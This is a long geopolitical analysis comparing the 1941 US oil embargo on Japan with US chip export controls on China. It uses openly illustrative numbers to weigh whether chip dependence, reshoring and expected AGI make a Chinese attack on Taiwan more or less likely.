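Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that Japan's leaders agreed on 2 July 1941 to push into Indochina and Thailand even if this led to war with Britain and the United States. Japanese troops entered southern French Indochina on 25 July, which gave Japan bases for attacks on Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The next day Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States.

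Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States but did not order an oil embargo. He told his interior secretary, Harold Ickes, that the freeze would be a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could "jerk now and then". A Japanese buyer needed one licence to export the oil and another to pay for it with frozen dollars. A committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the dollars.

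On 31 July the acting secretary of state, Sumner Welles, proposed limiting oil exports to their 1935–36 level, and Roosevelt approved. Welles's letter also told him that Acheson's committee would hold Japan's oil applications "without action" for the time being. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure under which Japan could still pay for oil that had an export licence. But by 16 August Japan had licences for only $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil it had applied for, and the committee was withholding the dollars for that too, so Japan couldn't buy any of the oil its quota allowed.

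Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended the embargo. In Miller's account, he wanted to bring Japan "to its senses, not its knees", and Acheson slyly turned a temporary measure into an embargo. An Jae-ik thinks Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, tacitly supported the cutoff. Roosevelt had left daily decisions to the committee and approved Welles's letter. When the Japanese ambassador complained to him on 28 August, he repeated that Japan could buy its quota but changed nothing. This makes it hard to believe that Acheson simply deceived him. But it doesn't show that Roosevelt planned a lasting embargo in July, and one official's schedule called for limited trade to resume after two weeks.

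Britain and the Netherlands joined the United States in freezing Japan's assets. Together, the three countries eliminated between 50% and 75% of Japan's foreign trade, according to Record.

### From the embargo to Pearl Harbor

Japan had stored enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano told the emperor that the stockpile would last a year and a half in wartime. In September, the head of Japan's planning board predicted that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. By every estimate, Japan would become less able to fight with each month it waited.

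On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to keep negotiating while preparing for war. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted more time for diplomacy, but his war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to make concessions over China. Konoye resigned in October and Tojo replaced him. On 5 November the new government set a deadline of 25 November for a settlement, which it later extended to the 29th.

Japan's last offer was to leave southern Indochina at once if the Americans supplied oil, resumed trade and stayed out of its negotiations with China. Hull considered accepting this "virtually a surrender". Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China, and to abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy. Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. On 1 December the Japanese government chose war.

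Japan's main objective was Southeast Asia and its oil. It attacked Pearl Harbor because the American fleet there could have interfered, and the Philippines because American forces there were beside the route south. Japanese leaders assumed that seizing British and Dutch territory would bring the United States into the war anyway.

### Writers who apply the case to chips

James Gibney made the comparison as early as 2019, after Washington required American companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei. In Bloomberg Opinion's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban*, Gibney worried that economic pressure would strengthen hardliners in both countries and that an official like Acheson might take a policy further than the president intended, though Gibney didn't predict a war.

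The political scientist Graham Allison applied the embargo comparison to Taiwan in *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* (The National Interest, 2020). He asked whether Beijing might seize the island to solve Huawei's chip shortage, and estimated that captured TSMC factories could give China one to two years to develop its own technology. He thought an attack was possible but unlikely, partly because he expected the American ban to be "more bark than bite".

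Washington carried out the ban, and in October 2022 it extended chip controls to all of China. That month, James Rogan argued in the Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* that the new rules were necessary but made war more likely, because similar controls had led Japan to strike before it lost the means to fight. In 2023 the investor Ray Dalio said that "chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil sanctions*). But he also said that neither country wanted war, and named American support for Taiwanese independence as the breaking point.

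In 2025, after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, ChinaTalk republished *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an older interview with Nick Mulder, a historian of sanctions. Mulder points out that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are again jointly restricting a vital supply, this time with Japan and against China. "I'm not saying we're in the same situation yet," he adds. The Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) uses the 1941 embargo as a warning about economic pressure in general and does not mention chips.

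Events since then count against the simplest version of the analogy. Japan went to war 19 weeks after the freeze, whereas China has not attacked Taiwan in the more than four years since the chip controls of October 2022. This suggests that the controls have not put Beijing under the kind of time pressure that Tokyo felt, though it doesn't refute Allison, who thought war unlikely.

### Oil runs out, but chips last

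Japan's navy burned its reserves as it waited. Chips already installed in a data centre keep working for years.

The table compares Japan's position with China's in the earlier illustration of compute. It assumes that Japan had 24 months of oil and no imports. In the compute illustration, which uses invented figures, China starts with 2 units and makes 1 more each year, while the United States starts with 10 units and its compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

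| Time since the cutoff | Japan's remaining oil | China's compute | American lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 months | 2 units | 5 to 1 |
| One year | 12 months | 3 units | 8.3 to 1 |
| Two years | None | 4 units | 15.6 to 1 |

Japan was running out of oil, which its ships and aircraft could not move without. In this example, China's compute still doubles even as it falls further behind the United States, and its armed forces can keep operating on older chips. China therefore has a reason to hurry only if it thinks falling behind in AI is itself intolerable.

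Japan also stood to lose its naval advantage by waiting. By 1940 its navy was stronger than the American and British Pacific fleets combined, but the United States was rearming. China's forces are still growing, so waiting may improve its chances of taking Taiwan.

### Japan was already at war

By July 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and needed oil to continue. The Americans would not restore normal trade until Japan gave up what it had conquered. Accepting those terms would have meant admitting that the war had been for nothing. Mulder compares Japan's generals to commanders in Afghanistan in 2010 who promised that one more surge would bring victory.

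China is at peace and does not have to surrender any territory to get chips, so its leaders can tolerate the controls without the humiliation that Tokyo faced. But Washington has not named a concession that would end the controls, so China has no obvious way to get them eased.

Gibney notes that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Japan's leaders risked a long war they would probably lose, but they did not have to consider that it might begin with a nuclear exchange.

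### Oilfields are easier to capture than fabs

Japan could reasonably hope to use the wells and refineries it captured, because its engineers could repair damage done by the retreating Dutch and British. *World War II*, an amateur history site's chronology of Japan's oil supply, records that Japan took the oilfields intact, though the refineries were damaged, and was shipping crude oil in 1942.

Captured fabs would probably stop without their foreign suppliers. According to a 2026 War on the Rocks article, the production network behind TSMC, not TSMC alone, deters an attack. Allison's estimate of one to two years assumes the factories would keep working, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

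The comparison is even less useful for judging whether China would attack Taiwan to deny its chips to the United States. Japan had no such motive for attacking the Dutch East Indies, because the United States produced most of the world's oil itself. Today the United States restricts China's access to chips but also depends on chips made in Taiwan. Beijing may therefore have this motive, and the events of 1941 provide no evidence of how strong it is.

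### China has more alternatives

Japan tried to make its own oil from coal, building plants in Manchuria and northern Korea that used a process from the German company IG Farben. The process took enormous amounts of energy and coal, the army and navy ran competing projects, and the plants never produced enough. Japan had also tried to negotiate a larger supply of oil from the Dutch East Indies. Mulder thinks a deal could have covered Japan's basic needs, but Japan asked for too much and the talks failed in June 1941.

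China already makes some of its own AI chips, and a government that expects its production to improve has less reason to risk a war.

China can also retaliate economically. Japan had a little leverage in 1941, because the US Army worried about its supply of Japanese silk for parachutes. China's control of rare earths gives it much more. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (2026) describes the two countries testing each other's weak points. Beijing can use rare earths to bargain over chips without sending ships towards Taiwan.

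### The chip controls are closer to 1940

The freeze cut off most of Japan's foreign trade. Its oil imports fell from 5.9 million kilolitres in 1940 to 1.3 million in 1941, nearly all of which must have arrived before August. The chip controls cover a small part of China's trade. China can still buy most ordinary chips and sell its goods abroad, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the controls as porous, as the Cold War controls were.

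US chip export controls look more like the American measures of 1940 than the embargo of July 1941. The 1940 measures restricted only the best grades and left plenty of ways around the rules. They hurt Japan and made it more anxious to find other supplies, but they did not make it attack the United States. The nearest modern equivalent to July 1941 would be a freeze on China's dollar assets and a ban on ordinary chips, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Most of the differences between oil and chips would matter much less in that case, because China would be losing the trade its whole economy relies on. By Copeland's theory, Beijing might fear such a cutoff even before it happened.

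The United States moved from the 1940 measures to those of 1941 in little more than a year, partly through its licensing system. The order of 1 August 1941 banned only aviation fuel and the crude oil used to make it, and set quotas for the rest, although Allison writes that Roosevelt announced an embargo on all oil that day. Officials made the embargo total by not approving licence applications. American chip rules, including the November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad, also rely heavily on licences. Washington could tighten them a great deal without announcing a new policy, and Beijing might take the change for a deliberate decision even if it was partly the work of a few officials.

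### What American officials got wrong

The most useful lesson of 1941 comes from American officials' misjudgment of Japan, and it applies whether or not chips resemble oil. Barnhart found an overwhelming consensus in the State Department, from 1931 to 1941, that Japan was a giant with "feet of clay". Officials knew how much Japan depended on imports and concluded that it would never risk war with the United States, because the economic consequences would be catastrophic. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that "no rational Japanese" could have expected an attack to end in anything but disaster.

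Some American forecasts were right. In the spring of 1941, two US government studies concluded that Japan would have to occupy the Dutch East Indies without imported oil, and estimated that it had enough oil for about two years of war. In July, Ruth Bacon of the State Department wrote in *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* that the department had worried about an attack on British or Dutch territory, which might draw the United States into war. It had not expected an embargo to lead to a direct attack on the United States. Bacon thought even a move against the Indies had become less likely for the time being, because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from all sides.

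A recent success may have made the Americans overconfident. In the summer of 1940, the United States and Britain briefly restricted oil to Spain to keep its dictator, Francisco Franco, from joining Germany. Spain needed only six tankers a month, and stopping two of them in Houston was a sufficient warning. Mulder thinks this encouraged Washington to try the same with Japan. But Spain was exhausted after its civil war and Germany had no oil to spare for it, whereas Japan had a powerful navy and could reach an oil-producing colony.

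In terms of the model of Beijing's decision, Acheson considered only what Japan would lose by attacking. Those losses were enormous, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that Tokyo would be "burnt to the ground three times". But Japan's leaders compared war with waiting, which they expected would lose them either their empire or the fuel to defend it.

The 1941 embargo matters for any claim that China would never attack Taiwan because it has too much to lose, and for Pottinger's plan to deter Beijing by keeping it dependent. China's dependence on foreign chips, machines and customers gives it a strong reason for restraint as long as its leaders find peace tolerable. In 1941, American officials had good figures on Japan's oil but misjudged how its leaders would weigh them. Barnhart advises finding out how China's government makes decisions and who influences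 them, which means having as many Americans in China as possible.

### Leniency had a cost too

The United States imposed the embargo in response to aggression that had already begun. Japan had occupied Manchuria, much of China and northern Indochina before Roosevelt froze its assets, and its leaders had accepted the risk of war with the United States more than three weeks earlier. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the Pacific War and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. An Jae-ik believes that the two countries wanted incompatible orders in East Asia and could not have resolved this through diplomacy. If they are right, the embargo affected the timing of the war more than its likelihood.

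Jonathan Utley, another historian of the period, is less sure. In a passage that Gibney quotes, he suggests that if the confrontation had been delayed until the spring of 1942, it "might have been avoided indefinitely", because American forces would have been much stronger and a German victory less certain.

Continuing to sell oil would have provided that time. Bacon's memorandum shows that two years of sales had already given the United States time to strengthen its defences in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain time to reinforce Singapore, while the war in China wore Japan down. But the sales also helped Japan fight that war and build up reserves for the next one. In the 11 weeks to the end of May 1941, American companies shipped Japan 4.65 million barrels of oil, more than in the previous eight and a half months. Vice President Henry Wallace warned Hull in May that Japan might use American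 supplies in a war against the United States.

Selling advanced chips to China involves a similar trade-off, although the chip controls, unlike the oil embargo, are not a response to a war the other country has started. Sales might make peace more attractive to Beijing, but they would also add to what it could use in a war. China could also keep using the chips long after Washington stopped selling them, whereas Japan would have burned most of its American oil within two years.

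## What Chinese self-sufficiency and American reshoring change

China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chips by making its own, which does not require a war, whereas Japan tried to end its dependence on American oil by conquering a colony that had oil. The United States has persuaded TSMC to build fabs in Arizona, a policy called reshoring. If both efforts succeeded, closing Taiwan's fabs would do little harm to either country's AI industry. Neither effort is close to finished, and the risk of war in the meantime depends a good deal on which country succeeds first.

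### Where China stood in late 2026

Most leading AI chips need a manufacturing process of 7 nanometres or smaller. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that has one (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Shilov (2026, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*) reports that SMIC's latest version, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as N6, TSMC's improved 7-nanometre process. SMIC makes these chips without EUV machines, which it cannot buy, but they are slower and less efficient than modern chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 also found a large efficiency gap (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). TSMC was already selling 2-nanometre chips, which brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC 2026, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing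 Co Ltd Earnings Call*).

China's more immediate problem is making enough chips. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that limited production holds back China's attempt to replace Nvidia more than chip design does. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, which left little room to increase output.

*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, nearly 15 times as much, according to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call. SMIC's co-chief executive said that demand for AI-related products such as specialised memory and controller chips had grown faster than expected. These are not the processors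 that train and run AI models, so the record revenue is weak evidence that SMIC can make many more of those processors.

Huawei's chip designs are advancing faster than the fabs that must make them. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The company also plans a new version every year through 2029.

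AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed them data quickly enough. In September the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production using a new generation of its technology, but the two chips it unveiled were a low-power type used mainly in phones and laptops. Both announcements appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that has reason to emphasise successes. China is further behind in chipmaking machines, with no working EUV machine of its own expected before 2030.

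Until November 2026, Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall with bought, smuggled and rented chips from Taiwan. TSMC also still made AI chips for some Chinese designers on its 7-nanometre process, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

New American rules closed that last route on 19 November. TSMC halted the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. It now generally offers those customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, for chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. The new rules, the end of H200 shipments and the new limits on rented computing left a gap that smuggling cannot easily fill.

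China's largest internet companies are moving chip spending to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift as much as half of its Nvidia budget, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). But domestic fabs cannot keep up with demand, and three of the article's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

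By December 2026, China had lost most of its access to Taiwan's advanced fabs and could not yet replace them. A country in that position and a self-sufficient one both have little to lose if the fabs close, but only the self-sufficient one can be confident of keeping up in AI.

### How self-sufficiency affects the decision to attack

In the model of Beijing's decision, self-sufficiency changes four terms. It lowers S, the value of seizing the fabs, because China would have good fabs already. It raises W, the value of waiting, because China would have less fear of falling behind. Both changes favour peace. But it also lowers L, what China loses when Taiwan's chips stop, and raises D, the value of denying those chips to the United States, because China could keep building up its compute during the halt. Self-sufficiency makes war less likely if

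fall in pS + rise in W > fall in L + rise in D

The invented numbers in the earlier examples give a sense of how large these effects could be. Seizing the fabs added only about 2.5 points to the score for attacking, so pS can fall by no more than that. Export controls had already lowered L to 5.

If Xi regards AI as a useful but ordinary technology, D and W hardly change. Self-sufficiency then removes 2.5 points of temptation and 5 points of restraint, making war very slightly more likely. Suppose instead that he dreads American AGI, and that good Chinese chips would raise W from −20 to −5. Even if D rose by 5, the left side would be 17.5 and the right side 10, so self-sufficiency would favour peace.

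L can't fall below zero, but W can fall very far if Beijing expects a disaster. Self-sufficiency therefore reduces the risk of war most when Beijing is most afraid of losing the AI race. When Beijing isn't afraid, self-sufficiency removes a small restraint on war.

D complicates this, because a China halfway to self-sufficiency could be more dangerous than one that had barely started. If China made only a few AI chips, it would stay far behind the United States even after Taiwan's fabs closed. If it made enough to keep pace anyway, it would have no need to close them. In between, China would still be falling behind in peacetime but would make enough chips to catch up while Taiwan's fabs were shut.

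The effect of Chinese self-sufficiency also depends on which chips China learns to make. Making its own ordinary chips, such as those for power management, could lower L a great deal, because ordinary chips account for most of what China still stands to lose. It would do little for W beyond making China less vulnerable to sanctions, since Beijing does not fear losing the AI race for lack of such chips. Export controls have already removed most of AI chips' contribution to L, so making those at home would mainly relieve China's fear of falling behind. Chinese progress in ordinary chips is therefore more worrying for Taiwan, although Washington has put far more effort into stopping progress in AI chips.

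The two main effects also arrive at different times. W can rise as soon as Chinese leaders believe that self-sufficiency is coming, but L falls only when domestic chips replace foreign ones. The safest stage may therefore be when the programme is unfinished but seems to be going well, because Beijing has reason to be patient and still needs its foreign suppliers. The most dangerous may be when the programme has replaced most ordinary chips but stalled on AI chips.

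Chinese opinion in late 2026 was divided on the programme's progress. Industry observers in Global Times predicted much greater breakthroughs within three years, while executives and analysts in the AsiaOne report said there was no guarantee that domestic technology would narrow the gap with Nvidia.

### The proposal to bar Chinese companies from foreign fabs

In September 2026, before Washington closed the route to TSMC, Hsiao reported in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Chinese regulators were considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas fabs for advanced chips. Hsiao infers that China already assumes it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan, and counts the proposal as evidence against a seizure motive.

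The ban would have left China with fewer good AI chips for some years in return for a stronger industry later. It would have changed little for Huawei, which TSMC had been unable to supply since 2020, but other designers would have had to leave a 7-nanometre process at TSMC and wait for capacity at SMIC. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would win, would be unlikely to accept that shortage. The proposal is therefore evidence against urgency about AGI as well as against a seizure motive.

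It is not strong evidence of either. Regulators were only considering the ban, and they may have expected Washington to cut off China's access to TSMC anyway, as American rules did two months later. In that case, China would have been giving up something it was about to lose. Beijing could also want TSMC's fabs eventually and still want SMIC to have the orders now.

Hsiao's inference also does not address the motive to deny the United States TSMC's chips. If TSMC's fabs closed, Chinese companies that had already stopped using them would lose no further supply of advanced chips, while the United States would lose as much as before.

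### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in volume in late 2024. The plant's yield, the share of chips that work, now matches yields in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, cited by the market research firm TrendForce. TSMC has finished building a second fab and has brought forward production there to the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's report. It plans to start moving equipment into a third in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

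In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the planned total at 12 fabs and packaging plants. The pledge followed a January trade agreement in which Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods and Taiwan promised about $250 billion of investment in American technology (Fortune, 2026).

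Arizona's packaging capacity lags behind its fabs, and in 2025 the advanced chips made there still depended on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has announced the start of construction on a packaging plant in Arizona (Pollard and Brown, 2026, *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*). Production is expected to start in 2028, according to DQ India's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*. Until then, a war that closed Taiwan's packaging plants would also delay AI chips made in Arizona, unless another company could package them.

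Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Other estimates are much lower:

- Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects the United States to have less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).
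- TrendForce has projected that the United States will have over 20% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030 and Taiwan 58%, down from 71% in 2021, as I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reported.
- TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once its planned fabs there are complete, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

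These estimates measure different things, and all predate the July pledge. But the extra money will probably do little by 2029, and the 50% target looks unachievable. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production. When an analyst asked for the schedule of the new investment, Wei said it would depend on the market. Hsiao adds that shortages of labour and water could slow construction.

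TSMC is also expanding at home. Zhang's report counts 13 fabs and packaging plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, over 90% of TSMC's total capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan. In *Chip competition is getting fierce* (Liao 2026), a Taiwanese researcher says TSMC aims to keep Taiwan the main centre of production and learning, while foreign fabs serve local customers and provide a reserve.

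Arizona's fabs are less independent of Taiwan than their share of output suggests. If Taiwan were cut off, American fabs might keep making existing chips, but they would lose much of the organisation that develops the next generation. Wei told analysts that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

### What reshoring changes for Beijing

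Reshoring lowers D, because the United States would lose less if Taiwan's fabs closed. In the earlier calculation, a one-year halt with no other source of chips left American compute at 40% of its expected level. If Arizona supplied 15% of new American AI chips, compute would be at 49% of that level, and if it supplied 30%, compute would be at 58%.

Washington could do better by giving AI priority. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and phones 22%. If Arizona had 30% of the company's capacity and devoted it all to high-performance computing, it could provide roughly 45% of the normal supply of these chips. American compute would then reach about 67% of its expected level. This would delay new phones, which seems tolerable in a war.

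Critics worry that Beijing might attack before the American fabs are ready. Chen Wenling, the Chinese economist, called for China to seize TSMC partly because the company was building fabs in the United States. According to RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'*, she thought this made a seizure more urgent because the fabs would make it easier for Washington to sanction China.

In their 2022 article, Jared McKinney and Mark Rosenblatt argue that TSMC should move research and leading-edge production abroad, even though they concede that this would "quite possibly" give Beijing an extra short-term reason to invade. They would rather accept that danger early because they expect the military balance to keep shifting in China's favour.

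In the model, the temptation to hurry appears small. Suppose D, the value of denial, is 10 points and reshoring will remove 30% of it. Beijing then loses 3 points by waiting. In the earlier examples, each extra percentage point in China's chance of victory was worth 1.6 points, so a gain of just two percentage points from a stronger PLA would more than offset that loss. Reshoring creates a serious reason to hurry only if Beijing values denial far more than this, which again requires a strong belief in the importance of AGI.

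By the same arithmetic, reshoring could also make war more likely. If the United States became less willing to defend Taiwan because it no longer needed the island's chips, Beijing might raise its estimate of its chance of victory. A rise of two percentage points would be enough to cancel the 3-point benefit. Whether reshoring makes war less likely therefore depends on how much American support for Taiwan rests on chips. As long as Arizona makes only a minority of them, most of that reason for defending the island will remain.

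McKinney and Rosenblatt see a further benefit. They think China would be more worried by a war in which it lost its supply of leading-edge chips while its rivals kept theirs than by one in which everyone lost supply. The usual "silicon shield" argument is that Taiwan's role in chipmaking deters an attack because the whole world would suffer if the fabs closed.

Threatening to cut off China's supply of AI chips was reasonable in the summer of 2022, before the October export controls. China isn't getting those chips now, so moving production to Arizona can no longer serve as that threat, though it can still protect American AI.

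### Four combinations of dependence

The table shows how the model's chip terms, D and L, combine in the four cases. It assumes that denying chips to a dependent United States is worth 10 points to Beijing, and that a dependent China loses 20 points when the fabs close. A positive score is a reason for Beijing to attack, and a negative score is a reason to hold back.

| | The United States depends on Taiwan | The United States does not depend on Taiwan |
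|---|---|---|
| China depends on Taiwan | 10 − 20 = −10. Both lose chips, so Beijing has some reason to hold back. | 0 − 20 = −20. Only China loses chips, so Beijing has the strongest reason to hold back. |
| China does not depend on Taiwan | 10 − 0 = +10. Only the United States loses chips, so Beijing has the strongest reason to attack. | 0 − 0 = 0. Neither loses chips, so they do not affect the decision. |

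With these numbers, mutual dependence on Taiwan is somewhat safer than mutual independence, because China has more to lose than to gain. That result could easily reverse. If Beijing valued denial at 30, mutual dependence would score +10 and mutual independence would still score 0. People who disagree about whether chips protect or endanger Taiwan may simply be assuming different values for D and L.

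Whichever of them is right, the order in which the two countries become self-sufficient matters. If the United States does so first, the score falls to −20 before rising to 0. If China does so first, the score climbs to +10 before ending at 0. The two paths start and end at the same scores but differ by 30 points in between.

The middle stages differ by D + L, while the starting and end points differ by the gap between D and L. If D and L are both above zero, the middle stages always differ by more. With D at 30 and L at 20, the middle stages differ by 50 points and the starting and end points by 10.

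An end point could last for decades, and a small yearly risk adds up. But the middle stage could also last many years, and it covers the period in which some AI developers expect AGI. The table also leaves out W, which self-sufficiency would improve, and any change in American willingness to fight.

In late 2026, both countries still depend on Taiwan for ordinary chips. For advanced AI chips, the situation is already close to one in which only the United States does, mainly because Washington cut off China's supply years before fabs in Arizona could replace Taiwan's. Beijing therefore has the low L of a self-sufficient country without the higher W that good domestic chips would bring. On these incentives alone, the United States would have done better to build its own fabs before restricting sales to China, although it had other reasons for the controls.

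China has too few fabs to benefit much yet from a halt in Taiwanese chip production, which limits the danger. The danger will grow if SMIC expands faster than TSMC can build in Arizona, and their relative pace matters most in the next few years. American dependence on Taiwan will fall slowly, with chip packaging in the United States due in 2028 and perhaps a fifth of the world's advanced capacity there in 2030. Washington could restore some of China's dependence much sooner by granting export licences, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies use them.

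## Whether expected AGI creates a closing window

China could put up with a shortage of AI chips for several years if it expected to catch up afterwards. Its leaders would have less reason for patience if they thought the United States was about to build AGI and would keep the advantage for good. They might then see an attack that closed Taiwan's fabs as their last chance to stop it. This closing-window argument attributes five beliefs to Beijing:

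1. AGI is near.
2. The United States will build it first.
3. American AGI would leave China permanently subordinate.
4. Using force over Taiwan would prevent this.
5. That gamble is better than waiting.

### Why Beijing would need all five beliefs

If AGI is distant, Beijing can decide later how to respond. If China expects to build AGI first, or at about the same time, it has no American lead to prevent. It could probably tolerate an American lead that lasted only a few years. If closing the fabs would not stop American AGI, China would suffer a war and still end up subordinate to the United States. Even a leader who held the first four beliefs might prefer to bargain, or to hope that Washington would use its power gently.

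Patell and Guest offer a formula that covers part of this. In their model, a state goes to war with a rival that may soon become dominant if the expected damage from that dominance is greater than the cost of fighting. The model assumes that war always stops the rival. Without that assumption, Beijing attacks Taiwan if

r × e × V > N

Here r is the chance that American AGI will subordinate China if Beijing waits, e is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and V is how bad subordination would be. N is the net loss from attacking before counting any effect on American AI. In the earlier worked example, with export controls holding L at 5, attacking scored 50 − 70 − 5 = −25, so N is 25.

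Suppose Xi believes there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, an 80% chance that the United States would then build it first, and a 50% chance that this would permanently subordinate China. Multiplying these gives r = 0.2. If an attack had a 25% chance of preventing that outcome, he would attack only if V exceeded 500, five times Taiwan's whole political value. If he instead put each of the first three chances at 90% and the attack's chance of success at 50%, he would attack if V exceeded about 69.

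These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly moderate doubts compound. If any of them were zero, there would be no motive. Xi would be likely to form these beliefs together, because the people who could persuade him that AGI is near would probably also tell him that it is decisive. The motive could therefore go from negligible to serious quickly.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

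The most direct research on this question is the 2025 RAND study by Burdette and Demelash. It leaves aside whether AGI is technically possible and asks what would happen to international stability if AI kept advancing towards it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025):

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
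- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that a stronger rival would make excessive demands

According to the study, the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that has fallen behind can expect time to catch up.

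Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", a wider category than preventive war because a state can attack a rival's data centres without starting a full war.

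An invasion of Taiwan scores poorly on the second and third variables. Closing the fabs would slow American AI without stopping it, and an invasion would hurt China more than most other ways of doing so. According to a passage of the study that Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without causing a general war, but an invasion of Taiwan could easily cause one.

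But Taiwan's fabs are also the kind of target the study warns about. It recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites, but no one can quickly disperse the world's leading chip factories.

### Why the monopoly finding matters for Taiwan

A country that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have new weapons to protect its lead, while a country trying to prevent a rival's AGI has to risk war over something that does not exist yet. This would explain the study's view that attacks to preserve a monopoly are more likely than attacks made before AGI exists.

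Because China is behind, attacking Taiwan to stop American AGI would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly. It is more likely than such an attack that the United States would build AGI first and then attack China's AI programme to keep its lead. CNAS has publicly recommended that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If Chinese planners concluded that American AGI would eventually lead to an attack on China, waiting would look worse to them, and the fourth variable in the RAND framework would rise.

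The finding also suggests a danger that is missing from the usual argument. If China unexpectedly built AGI first, the United States would need chips from Taiwan to catch up, which would give Beijing a new reason to close the fabs. China's improving AI industry may therefore ease Beijing's fear of falling behind but also tempt it to cut off Taiwan's chips, although if China already had AGI, it might see little need to fight for its lead.

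Burdette and Demelash based these findings on reasoning about scenarios, since no country has ever had AGI to defend. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers contrary evidence from a war game about the race to superintelligence, in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked. Players in such games have usually accepted that the technology is transformative, and they don't suffer the consequences of war, so the result is better evidence of how countries would act on that belief than of how many hold it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to interfere with any bid for AI dominance, but through sabotage, which is easier to reconcile with a low risk of war.

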